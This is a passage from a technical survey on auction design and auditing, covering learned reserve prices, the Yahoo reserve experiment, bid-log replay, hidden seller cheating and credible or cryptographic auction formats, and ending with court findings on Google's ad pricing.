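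Lazy reserves are easy to compute. The seller groups past auctions by their highest bidder and handles each bidder separately. The seller only needs to check reserves equal to the highest and second-highest bids in that bidder's group, because between two neighboring candidates a higher reserve raises some prices and loses no sale. The seller sorts these candidates and moves up the list, losing one sale each time the reserve passes a highest bid, while the reserve becomes the price in one more auction each time it passes a second-highest bid. One pass finds the best reserve, even with a very large log. For eager reserves, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. A trained model can also predict a separate reserve for each auction from its features, as in *Objective Variables for Probabilistic Revenue Maximization in Second-Price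 Auctions with Reserve* (2015).

The data can mislead the seller too. If bidders know the reserve, those with lower values don't bid, so the seller could never learn from its logs that a lower reserve would earn more, as Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2014) point out in *Mechanism Design for Data Science*. Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, construct two distributions of values that agree above an old reserve of 1 and so produce the same records. The best reserve is 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other. In their tests on eBay bids, a seller that kept using the old opening bid as its reserve lost up to 54% of the best possible revenue. A very high reserve may therefore be a mistake that costs the seller money too, rather than the result of a well-tuned revenue objective.

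### Why a common reserve invites shading

If the seller keeps updating the reserve from everyone's bids, a bidder can also gain by bidding low to bring the reserve down. In the two-bidder example, suppose the seller always uses whichever common reserve would have earned the most on recent bids. If both bidders are honest, the reserve settles at 0.5. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, consider the case where one of them bids 0.378 whenever its value is between 0.378 and 0.667, and is honest otherwise. The cluster of bids at 0.378 brings the reserve down to that level. The shading bidder loses some auctions it should have won, but its average surplus rises by more than 30%, from 0.083 to 0.109. The seller's revenue drops from 0.417 to 0.383, a loss of over 40% of what the reserve had added.

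Slight shading is profitable because it costs the bidder much less than it saves. To lower the reserve by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the bidder must give up auctions in which its value is just above the new reserve. These auctions occur with probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, and each costs the bidder at most about $\varepsilon$, so the total cost is on the order of $\varepsilon^2$. In return, the bidder saves $\varepsilon$ in every auction where the reserve sets the price. A bidder with no rivals could push the reserve almost to zero.

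Each of these auctions, taken alone, is still a truthful second-price auction with zero regret. Only a test that tracks how today's bids affect later reserves could detect the incentive to shade bids. A bidder can run such a test statistically by varying its own bids.

### Personalized reserves restore truthfulness and keep the revenue

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh remove the incentive to shade bids with two rules. The seller computes each bidder's reserve from the rivals' bids only, so bidders cannot lower their own reserves by shading. The seller also uses the lazy format, in which only the highest bidder can win.

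The second rule prevents a less obvious trick. In an eager auction between two bidders, one could bid 1 whenever its value is above 0.5. The seller would conclude that values are high and set the rival's reserve at 1, which shuts the rival out of every auction. The overbidder would then face only its own reserve of 0.5, raising its surplus by 50%, from 1/12 to 1/8. In the lazy format it gains nothing by shutting out the rival, because the item goes unsold when the rival bids highest but misses its reserve.

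With both rules, the mechanism is dynamically incentive compatible, meaning that honest bidding is safe over time, and its revenue approaches that of Myerson's auction as the number of past bids grows. In the two-bidder example, both reserves converge to 0.5, so, as with the fixed reserve, the bidders lose half their surplus and the seller keeps the entire gain in revenue.

Personalized reserves are common (court records describe a reserve price program of this kind at Google). When bidders differ, the version that learns each bidder's reserve from its rivals can set a higher reserve for the weaker bidder. If one bidder's values run from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.2 to 1.2, the weaker bidder gets a reserve of 0.6 and the stronger one gets 0.5, because each reserve reflects the other bidder's values. The seller loses only 1.9% of revenue compared with Myerson's auction. An operator that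 said its rules helped small advertisers could be setting higher reserves for them than for large ones, and the rules would still pass a truthfulness test.

A seller that can charge entrance fees can take even more. In the two-bidder example, each bidder expects a surplus of 1/6 from an auction with no reserve. The seller could ask each for a fee just below 1/6 before the bidder learns its value for the item, then run the auction without a reserve. Both bidders would pay the fee and bid honestly, and the seller would collect almost all of the 2/3 that the item is worth to the winner on average. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh show how to estimate the fees from rivals' bids. If a bidder refuses to pay, the seller enters simulated bids in its place, so that others gain little by driving it out. Any remaining benefit from lying shrinks as the learning phase gets longer.

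Kanoria and Nazerzadeh acknowledge that online advertising markets don't charge such fees. But an operator that did could truthfully describe its auction as efficient and very nearly incentive compatible, even though it left bidders with almost no surplus.

### The Yahoo experiment

The largest published test of learned reserves ran on Yahoo's search advertising in 2008. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes the experiment, which covered 461,648 keywords, all of which had a reserve of 10 cents per click. Each page had several ad positions, and an advertiser paid the bid of the advertiser one position below. This format is not exactly truthful, but it has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as a truthful auction.

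For each keyword, Yahoo recorded several weeks of bids and calculated the average number of bidders, the average bid and the spread of the bids, leaving out the top bid in each auction. It then simulated auctions with different distributions of values until the simulated figures matched the recorded ones, and calculated the revenue-maximizing reserve for the distribution that fit. The median reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth of the keywords had reserves of 72 cents or more.

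For most keywords, Yahoo moved the reserve only 40%, 50% or 60% of the distance from 10 cents to the estimated optimum, partly out of caution about an untested theory. This sacrificed little revenue: in simulations of a typical keyword with two bidders, a reserve of 10 cents earned 63% of the maximum revenue and a reserve halfway to the optimum earned 93%. Anyone who used the formula above to infer Yahoo's objective from its reserves would have wrongly concluded that the company gave some weight to welfare, when it was being careful about revenue.

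The new reserves applied to 438,632 randomly chosen keywords, and the other 23,016 kept the old one. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June with 30 days in August. The average page showed 0.91 fewer ads. Revenue per keyword rose by nearly 13% relative to the control group, but this estimate was fragile. Search volumes had shifted with events such as the Beijing Olympics, and dropping a single control keyword cut the estimate to about 8%. Holding each keyword's search volume at its earlier level gave a much more precise estimate of 2.7%.

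| Keywords | Estimated change in revenue |
| --- | --- |
| All | +2.7% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Estimated best reserve under 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Estimated best reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

The larger effect with few advertisers fits the theory. In a single-item auction with values spread evenly, the best reserve adds 25% to revenue with two bidders but only 0.3% with six, because only rarely is just one of six bidders above the reserve. When several ad positions are for sale, reserves still matter in larger auctions. In one of Ostrovsky and Schwarz's examples, they add 45% to revenue with six bidders.

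These are estimates from the 2009 working paper. The article later published under the same title (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) also reports that revenue rose substantially. Yahoo did not hide the revenue objective, at least from investors. On a 2008 earnings call, its president said the new reserves were probably the most important of the product changes behind that quarter's growth in revenue per search. The experiment measured revenue and the number of ads, but not the effect on advertisers' surplus.

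### Replaying the bid logs

An auditor with complete bid logs can measure what a reserve costs the bidders. The auditor takes each logged auction, works out who would have won and at what price under another rule, and compares the results with what actually happened. If the auction is truthful, the bids stand in for values, so the comparison covers bidder surplus as well as payments. Here is a replay of four auctions that ran with a reserve of 0.5:

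| Bids | Price charged | Price without reserve | Actual surplus | Surplus without reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | No sale | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If the operator announced a plain second-price auction, the replay shows that it broke its own rule in three auctions out of four. If it announced that a reserve might apply, it followed the rule, and the auditor has to compare the results with the stated objective instead. A seller that loses nothing by selling and claims to run an efficient market should have sold the fourth item. The reserve also halved the bidders' surplus.

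Paes Leme and colleagues ran replays of this kind on part of a day's real bids for five busy ad slots on a large exchange, with hundreds of thousands of auctions per slot. They calculated how much revenue various reserves would have added and how much welfare they would have destroyed. With the same reserves, the eager format added 13% to 25% more revenue than the lazy format and destroyed 30% to 40% less welfare. An auditor who knows every reserve therefore also needs to know how the auction applies them.

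An operator might offer a live experiment that applies reserves to randomly selected bidders, instead of sharing its logs. Under the eager format, this can lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. In the two-bidder example, setting a reserve of 0.5 for only one bidder cuts revenue from 0.333 to 0.292, because that bidder drops out half the time and the other gets the item for free. The auditor would conclude that reserves reduce revenue, although applying the reserve to both bidders raises it to 0.417.

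### When a replay goes wrong

A replay requires every bid, including those below the reserve. The log includes these low bids if the reserve is kept secret until after the bidding, as ad exchanges often do, but not if the reserve is public. In the two-bidder example, a public reserve would leave a quarter of the auctions with no bids and half with only one. The auditor would know only that each missing value was between 0 and 0.5, so revenue without the reserve could have been between 0.167 and 0.542. Actual revenue of 0.417 falls inside that range, so the auditor could not tell whether the reserve had raised revenue.

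Assumptions about demand can narrow the range. Marla and colleagues assume that the hazard rate, the relative rate at which demand falls as the price rises, never decreases. This sometimes identifies the revenue-maximizing reserve, but in other cases uncertainty remains no matter how many auctions the seller logs at the same reserves. Running a few auctions with no reserve is a better solution. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh suggest setting all reserves to zero with a small probability, without telling bidders when, to give them a stronger reason to bid honestly. An auditor could use those auctions as a benchmark.

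The replay also assumes that bidders would have made the same bids under the other rule, which is false if they bid below their values to lower a common reserve. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's example, a bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.378, so a replay would understate the bidder's surplus by 0.222 each time it won with such a bid.

Reserves can also lead advertisers to raise their bids. Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, introduced reserves in 12 field experiments with a large publisher that had previously used none. Revenue rose by 32% on average (35% in the published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*), and advertisers responded by bidding more. Choi and Mela attribute this to campaigns that must reach a minimum number of views. They estimate that 19% of advertisers raised their bids by about 20% to meet such a minimum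 without reserves, and that 32% raised them by about 25% with reserves. If an auditor replayed these higher bids without a reserve, the resulting prices would be too high, and the auditor would underestimate how much the reserve cost advertisers.

### How the traces of a reserve disappear

Even without logs, a bidder might notice a fixed reserve from its own payments. In the two-bidder example, two-thirds of all sales are at exactly 0.5. A second-price auction without a reserve would almost never produce the same price twice when values vary continuously, so this many sales at one price is strong evidence of a reserve.

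Personalized reserves put each bidder's spike at a different price, which blurs the pattern in pooled records. If the seller also relearns the reserves often or adjusts them to each item, the spikes spread out even within one bidder's records. A random reserve removes the spikes, which are the clearest sign of a reserve. Suppose the seller draws a new reserve between 0.4 and 0.6 for every auction. The auction is still truthful because the reserve doesn't depend on the bids. Average revenue falls only from 0.417 to 0.413, so the seller keeps 96% of what the fixed reserve added, and bidder surplus is still 1/6.

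An auditor with full logs does not need the spike, because whenever a winner paid more than the second-highest logged bid, something else set the price. The auditor should also check which reserve the seller applied, since Kanoria and Nazerzadeh note that exchanges often tell bidders one reserve and calculate payments with a different, possibly higher one. If the log omits the applied reserve, the auditor cannot tell whether the excess came from a real reserve or from a fake bid that the seller left out of the log.

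## False and altered bids: how a seller can break the payment rule unseen

A false bid can raise revenue while every item still goes to the rightful winner, unlike a reserve price, which raises revenue by changing who wins. In the second-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the winner should pay the lower value, which averages 1/3. If the seller instead charges winners their own bids, and unsuspecting bidders keep bidding honestly, the average price doubles to 2/3, bidder surplus falls to zero, and welfare stays the same. An auditor would find no sign of a hidden revenue objective in the allocation, because the formula that ties payments to the allocation applies only when the seller charges what the truthful rules require.

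*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) collects examples of such practices. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids. In 2017 a trade newsletter reported that some companies auctioning online ads raised the price floor after the bids had come in. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) cites an estimate that, in one sample from eBay Motors, about 9% of bidders were shills and 22% of listings contained shill bids.

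### Departures with an innocent explanation

To define what a seller can get away with, Akbarpour and Li picture an auctioneer who telephones each bidder separately. A bidder knows what the auctioneer told it, what it answered, whether it won and what it paid. Call all this the bidder's observation, $o_i$. A departure from the rules is safe if, for every bidder $i$ and every list of values $v$, there is some list of rival values $\hat v_{-i}$ for which

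$$o_i^{\text{departure}}(v) = o_i^{\text{rules}}(v_i, \hat v_{-i}).$$

A seller's departure from the rules is safe if everything the bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if no safe departure earns the seller more on average than following the rules.

In the earlier example, the seller charges 9 on bids of 10 and 5. The winner's innocent explanation is that a real rival bid 9, and the loser's is that someone bid more than 5. These explanations contradict each other, but the bidders won't discover this if they never share information. The seller could even charge 10, since a rival might also have bid 10.

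The definition also covers altered bids and prices. In another of Akbarpour and Li's examples, a middleman passes a seller's price to a buyer and earns a 10% commission. If the seller asks for 100, the middleman can quote 110, pay the seller 90 and keep 20 instead of 10. Both sides see a deal that an honest middleman could have made. (Project Bernanke, a Google program known from court records, likewise worked by changing bids between the advertiser and the auction.)

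### A price that follows the winner's own bid

A seller that always charged the full bid would soon give itself away, because exact ties are rare. In *Learning against Non-credible Auctions*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2023), a team from Peking University and Taobao, study a seller that takes only part of the gap. If the winner bids $b$ and the top rival bid is $d$, the winner pays

$$p = \alpha d + (1-\alpha)\,b.$$

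The weight $\alpha$ measures the seller's honesty. At $\alpha = 1$ the auction is second-price, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is a first-price auction that the seller calls second-price. The formula also gives the average payment to a seller that charges the full bid with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise follows the second-price rule.

Suppose the bidder bids 1, the top rival bid is 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.8$. The price is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. The bidder sees only the 0.6, which would also be the honest price if the top rival had bid 0.6. Any $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 1 fits this price for some rival bid between 0 and 0.6, so the bidder can't tell from one price whether the seller is honest.

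Seeing the price for a second bid would help if the rival bid stayed the same. Had the bidder bid 0.8 instead of 1, the price would have fallen by 0.04 to 0.56. That is a slope of 0.2, which equals $1-\alpha$. In an honest second-price auction, the slope would be zero. But in live auctions rival bids vary, and a higher bid also wins against stronger rivals. When rival bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average price per win rises by half of any increase in the bid even if the seller is honest, so a bidder's test has to correct for this effect.

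Bidders who know $\alpha$ will shade. Against rival bids spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best bid for a value $v$ is

$$b^* = \frac{v}{2-\alpha},$$

or 83% of the value when $\alpha = 0.8$. If both bidders in the two-bidder auction know that $\alpha$ is 0.8 and shade accordingly, the average price falls back to 1/3, exactly what an honest seller would earn. If both trust the seller and bid honestly, the average price is 0.4, a gain of 20%. In this example the scheme makes money only from bidders who don't expect it, which gives the seller a reason to keep it secret.

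### What a bidder can learn about the seller

Wang and colleagues ask how well one bidder can do over $T$ auctions when it has to learn the situation as it goes. They compare its total gain with that of a bidder who knew both $\alpha$ and the distribution of the top rival bid from the start. The table shows how fast the shortfall grows, ignoring constants and, except in the fourth row, logarithmic factors. (They call the shortfall regret, but it is a different quantity from the regret of a mechanism.)

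| What the bidder knows | What it sees after each auction | Growth of the shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha = 1$ | Its own result | None |
| $\alpha$, strictly between 0 and 1 | Its own result | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| $\alpha = 0$ | Its own result | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Rival bid distribution, but not $\alpha$ | Its own result | At most $\log^2 T$ |
| Neither | Its own result | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Neither | Its own result, and a price even when it loses | $\sqrt{T}$ |

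Over a million auctions, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The jump at $\alpha = 0$ comes from a loss of information. A winner who knows that $\alpha$ is 0.8 can calculate the rival bid from the price of 0.6, as $(0.6 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0$ the price is the winner's own bid, so it gives no information about the rival's.

When the bidder knows the distribution of rival bids, it can estimate $\alpha$ by finding the value at which its predicted total gain equals its actual total gain. Suppose rival bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bidder always bids 1. An honest seller would charge 0.5 on average. If the average price is 0.6, the estimate is $\alpha = 0.8$. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of auctions. The $\log^2 T$ result requires some smoothness in the distribution of rival bids, but a weaker guarantee of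 about $\sqrt{T}$ holds for any continuous distribution.

Wang and colleagues write that an estimate clearly below 1 confirms cheating, whatever charging rule the seller really uses. That is too strong if the seller may have a secret reserve, because a reserve of about 0.45 would also produce an average price of 0.6 in this example. A fixed reserve differs in that it doesn't move with the winner's bid.

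If the bidder knows neither $\alpha$ nor its rivals and sees only its own results, the best available method is to try a range of bids and keep using the ones that earn the most, without estimating $\alpha$. A bidder can therefore learn to bid well against a dishonest seller without finding out that the seller is dishonest.

The last row applies only if the platform tells losers what price would have won. Wang and colleagues assume that the seller falsifies this figure with the same $\alpha$. For example, the seller tells a loser who bid 0.3 against a rival bid of 0.5 that the winning price was 0.46, which tempts the loser to bid more next time. The bidder can use these extra figures to estimate $\alpha$ and the rival bids together, as long as $\alpha$ is not too close to zero and the distribution has a suitable shape.

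All these results assume that $\alpha$ never changes. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a bidder could still learn if the charging rule varied over time. It could easily vary if a trained model set $\alpha$ separately for each auction.

### How people cheat when they can

Do sellers take the opportunity? Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of East Anglia with 285 participants. Each group had one seller and two buyers, and the buyers drew values between 0 and 100. The groups changed anonymously after each of the ten rounds, so no seller could build a reputation. Sellers kept the revenue. There were three versions of the auction:

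- In the first-price auction, the winner automatically paid its own bid.
- In the credible second-price auction, the winner automatically paid the lower bid.
- In the non-credible second-price auction, the seller saw both bids, chose the winner and could charge any price up to the winner's bid. The instructions stated the second-price rule, but nothing enforced it.

In theory, sellers in the non-credible auction always charge the full bid, and buyers foresee this and bid half their value, as in the first-price auction. Revenue should average 33 in all three versions.

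Of the 48 sellers in the non-credible auction, 23 overcharged in every round, 22 in some rounds and 3 never. Only six charged the full bid every time. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.4. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to overcharge for every 10 tokens added to the gap.

| Auction | Average bid as a share of value | Average revenue |
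| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible second-price | 1.01 | 36 |
| Non-credible second-price | 0.83 | 53 |
| First-price | 0.74 | 50 |

Buyers in the non-credible auction bid below their values, but by less than in the first-price auction, as if they expected to pay a price between the top two bids. Sellers who could cheat earned almost 50% more than under an enforced second-price rule. Deception doesn't explain all of this gain, since buyers also bid too much in the first-price auction, where revenue was nearly as high.

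Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers held back because they disliked breaking a rule. They ran another version with 72 participants in which sellers had the same powers but the instructions didn't mention a second-price rule. Sellers now took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid 75% of their value, about the same as in the first-price auction. This is good evidence that the stated rule restrained people. A pricing model trained for revenue would have no such restraint unless its designers put one into the objective or the code.

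### Formats that a seller has no reason to break

One remedy is to choose an auction in which cheating doesn't pay. Akbarpour and Li work out which formats qualify when bidders are alike, their values are independent and meet Myerson's regularity condition, only winners pay and the auction maximizes expected revenue. No such auction is truthful, credible and static (meaning that each bidder acts once, as with sealed bids). Each standard format has two of the three properties:

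| Format, with the best reserve | Truthful | Credible | Static |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending | Yes | Yes | No |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it should pay. More generally, Akbarpour and Li prove that in any credible auction, a bidder who can win without acting again must already know its price. In a credible sealed-bid auction, the price therefore can't depend on rival bids, so bidders have to bid less than the item is worth to them.

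An ascending auction avoids the problem by raising the price until one bidder remains. The seller could still invent a rival over the telephone, but it doesn't know how high the last real bidder would go. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one drops out at 0.6. The seller can sell at 0.6 or push the price to 0.7 with a false bid. The remaining bidder would stay in with probability 0.75, so the false bid earns 0.525 on average, less than the 0.6 from selling right away.

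But if the first bidder drops out at 0.2, pushing the price to 0.5 earns the seller 0.3125 on average instead of 0.2. False bids are therefore profitable up to the revenue-maximizing reserve of 0.5 and unprofitable above it. Akbarpour and Li say the ascending auction is credible because it is optimal for the seller. An operator that promises an ascending auction with no reserve, for the sake of efficiency, can use false bids to secretly impose the reserve of 0.5, which halves the bidders' surplus just as an announced reserve would. A first-price auction without a reserve doesn't have this weakness, since a false bid can't change what the winner owes.

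The choice between the formats often depends on speed. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, point out that ad auctions must finish in milliseconds, while the number of bidders alone does not limit how many rounds an ascending auction can take. They attribute the move of major ad exchanges from second-price to first-price auctions to a desire for transparency.

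### Sellers who contact bidders one at a time

Even the first-price auction is less safe than the table suggests. Akbarpour and Li assume that every bidder knows the right reserve. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the seller has a private cost of selling and contacts bidders separately, as a house broker might.

In the paper's example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with zero cost should set a reserve of 1, and bidders with the higher value then bid 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose the zero-cost seller contacts the first bidder and receives a bid of 5/3. It then tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid.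 The seller earns 1.83 on average instead of 1.67, and neither bidder can tell that the other heard a different reserve.

If the early bids are disappointing, the seller can lower the reserve for the last bidder, who still bids as if all the others were competing. Banchio and colleagues prove that when costs and values vary continuously, the seller can almost always profit by departing from the optimal first-price auction in some such way. No static auction is both credible and optimal in their setting. The seller's advantage disappears once bidders expect the trick, because the first bidder then bids less.

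The ascending auction remains credible, because a seller who can return to the first bidder does better by letting the two bidders compete. Publicly announcing the reserve also makes the first-price auction credible again, unless the seller strikes a private deal with one bidder before the announcement. An auditor of a first-price market should therefore check that all bidders in an auction received the same reserve, which no bidder can check from its own records.

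### Hiding losing bids makes cheating easier

Bidders may want to hide their values from the seller, who could use them in later auctions. In a second-price auction, the seller needs to know who won and which losing bid sets the price, but not how far the other losing bids lie below it. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that hiding this unneeded information from the seller conflicts with credibility.

They study a seller who asks the bidders private questions, such as "Is your value at least 50?", and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the seller questions one bidder while two others have the highest possible value. If the questioned bidder has any lower value, that bidder loses and the value is below the price, so privacy requires the bidder to give the same answer for every lower value. The first question that reveals anything must therefore separate the highest possible value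 from all lower ones.

If the bidder has the highest value, the seller already knows how it would answer any later question. The seller can question the rivals, learn the true price and then send the winner a false series of questions that fits a higher price. With values of 100, 10 and 1, the true price is 10, but the seller can charge 100 and the winner will assume that a rival tied.

The result covers every procedure with a finite set of questions and no randomness, given at least three bidders and three possible values. The largest possible overcharge is sometimes close to the full range of values. In one procedure that lowers the threshold step by step, with three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the seller can raise the average price from 50 to about 75, which is the winner's full value on average.

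The conflict is only partial. A carefully ordered ascending auction is credible if the seller has to sell the item, under a somewhat weaker definition of credibility that considers only departures which never reduce revenue. This auction protects the winner's value but exposes low losing values. For example, a bidder who accepts a price of 1 and refuses 2 has revealed a value of 1. Alternatively, the seller can protect the low bids by announcing the price and the bidder who set it to everyone, but this makes that bidder's value public. If an operator withholds the price-setting bid to protect privacy, it also withholds the evidence that would expose a false one.

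### Sealing bids with cryptography

Ferreira and Weinberg take another route, which keeps the second-price rule and needs only two rounds. Their tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. To commit to a bid $b$, the bidder picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$$c = g^b h^r,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For any bid there is some $r$ that would have produced the same $c$, so $c$ reveals nothing about the bid. The bidder later opens the commitment by revealing $b$ and $r$. Opening it with a different bid would require solving a problem, the discrete logarithm, that cryptographers assume to be infeasible.

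In the simplest version, all bidders commit to their bids and the seller forwards the commitments to everyone. The bidders then open their commitments, and the seller forwards the opened bids. The seller can still add fake bidders, but it has to choose their bids before it sees any real ones.

That isn't enough. Real bidders sometimes lose their connection, so the auction needs a rule for bids that nobody opens. If such bids count as zero, the seller can submit a false bid and decide later whether to open it. Suppose the reserve is 1 and there is one real bidder, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller can commit to a false bid of 2 and open it only if the real bid is 2. It then earns 1 or 2 with equal probability, or 1.5 on average.

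Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who leaves a bid sealed and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1, a seller who hides the false bid collects 1 and pays 1, so a seller who uses the trick earns 1 on average, the same as an honest seller.

The fine needed to deter cheating depends on how often very high values occur. If the hazard rate never decreases, as with evenly spread values, a fine equal to the revenue-maximizing reserve is enough for any number of bidders. With somewhat heavier tails, a larger fine can reduce the gain from cheating to an arbitrarily small fraction of revenue, but not always to zero. With the heaviest tails, no fine works. For example, if a value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, the seller can plant a series of enormous false bids, each larger than the last, and open only those below the real bid. It rarely has to pay the fine, and with $n$ false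 bids it earns about $n$ instead of 1.

A public record helps in some of these cases. In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, bidders post their commitments publicly, for instance on a blockchain, so the seller can't show different lists to different bidders. This makes the auction fully credible for the intermediate distributions, including some with tails as heavy as those of the Pareto distributions often used for incomes. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the method to some sales of several items, such as ten identical slots with at most one per bidder. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails under more complicated limits on which bidders can win together.

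All these versions need a second round and deposits to cover the fines, and an honest bidder with a bad connection can lose its deposit. As with the ascending auction, the proofs cover only an auction that already maximizes revenue. If the operator has promised a second-price auction without a reserve, it can commit to a false bid of 0.5 and open it in every auction. The false bid then works exactly like a reserve of 0.5, and the operator pays no fines.

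### Proving that hidden rules were followed

Commitments can also seal the rules themselves. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) recall how the poet Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He left a secret reserve price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price. Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

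The seller first publishes a commitment to its complete rules and a proof that they are truthful and that no honest bidder can lose by taking part. After the bidders bid, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed rules produce it from those bids.

Suppose, for example, that the seller commits to a hidden price of 5 by sealing each of its binary digits, 101, separately. The buyer offers 3. The seller must then prove that the price is at least 4, which is 100 in binary, and can do so by proving only that the first sealed digit is a 1. The buyer learns only that the price is above 3, which the failed sale already implied.

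A seller can use the same method to run a second-price auction with a hidden reserve. If the reserve sets the price, the seller reveals it. If the reserve is higher than every bid or no higher than the second-highest bid, the seller proves that and keeps the reserve secret. The seller therefore can't raise the reserve after seeing the bids, the way the ad companies in the newsletter did.

Canetti and colleagues prove that a protocol of this kind exists for any mechanism, given standard cryptographic assumptions and apart from a tiny probability of error. Their simple examples need little computation, and they say these could run on a smartwatch, but those versions would need changes if quantum computers became practical. Bidders also have to trust the proof-checking software, which independent experts could audit. The final proof shows that the seller computed the price correctly from the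 list of bids, but not that every bid came from a real buyer.

The seller also chooses which properties to prove. Canetti and colleagues note that a designer might want to conceal whether the mechanism maximizes welfare or revenue. In the two-bidder auction with a reserve of 0.5, the operator could prove that the rules are truthful, that they were fixed in advance and that every price followed from them. The reserve would still halve the bidders' surplus, and the bidders would have no proof that the auction served its stated objective.

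If a regulator or the bidders insisted, an operator that claims to run an efficient market could also use the same cryptography to prove that its hidden rules always give the item to the highest bidder and that the reserve is zero. But a zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement, so an operator couldn't prove that its rules help small advertisers until someone defined which advertisers count as small and what counts as help.

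## Court records of hidden price changes in Google's ad auctions

Two antitrust cases against Google are useful to auditors because they document how much an operator can change prices before bidders notice. Google employees chose the methods, ran the experiments and decided what to launch, using statistical models for part of the tuning. The cases therefore don't show a trained network learning on its own to take money from bidders.

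In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads, the ads that look like ordinary search results. His opinion includes detailed findings on how Google raised the prices of those ads. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled against Google in a second case, about the tools that sell ad space on other companies' websites.

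### How Google scores and prices a search ad

Google sells each ad position on a search page separately. Internal slides from Google, which became a trial exhibit, describe a generalized second-price auction, the same kind of format that Yahoo used in its reserve price experiment. Google ranks the ads by a score that it calls long-term value, or LTV:

$$\text{LTV} = \text{bid} \times \text{pCTR} - \beta.$$

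The bid is what the advertiser offers per click. The predicted click-through rate, pCTR, is Google's estimate of the chance that a user clicks. The last term, $\beta$, is a charge for the cost of showing the ad to users, which Google calls "blindness" cost. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's score. With $w$ for the winner and $r$ for the runner-up, the price per click is

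$$\text{CPC}_w = \frac{\text{bid}_r \times \text{pCTR}_r - \beta_r + \beta_w}{\text{pCTR}_w}.$$

Suppose advertiser A bids \$4.00 with a predicted click rate of 10%, advertiser B bids \$3.00 with a rate of 6%, and $\beta$ is \$0.02 for both. A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.16, so A wins and pays \$1.80 per click. Without B, A would have needed only a score of zero and would have paid \$0.20. Google's pricing team saw this drop in price as a flaw of second-price auctions and looked for what it called "pricing knobs" to raise prices where competition was weak.

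### Squashing

One of these knobs is Google's version of squashing, which moves every ad's predicted click rate toward the highest one in the auction. A simple rule of this kind moves each rate by a fraction $s$ of the distance:

$$\text{pCTR}'_i = \text{pCTR}_i + s\,(\text{pCTR}_{\max} - \text{pCTR}_i).$$

In the example A already has the highest rate, so only B's rate changes.

| Fraction $s$ | B's adjusted click rate | B's score | A's price per click | Increase |
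| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0% | 0.160 | \$1.80 | |
| 0.075 | 6.3% | 0.169 | \$1.89 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 7.0% | 0.190 | \$2.10 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 0.220 | \$2.40 | 33% |

A wins the same position and gets the same clicks in every row, while B's bid and ad stay the same. According to the slides, the method "effectively simulates auction pressure". The allocation rule changes too, but only for bids that A didn't make, so nobody observes the difference.

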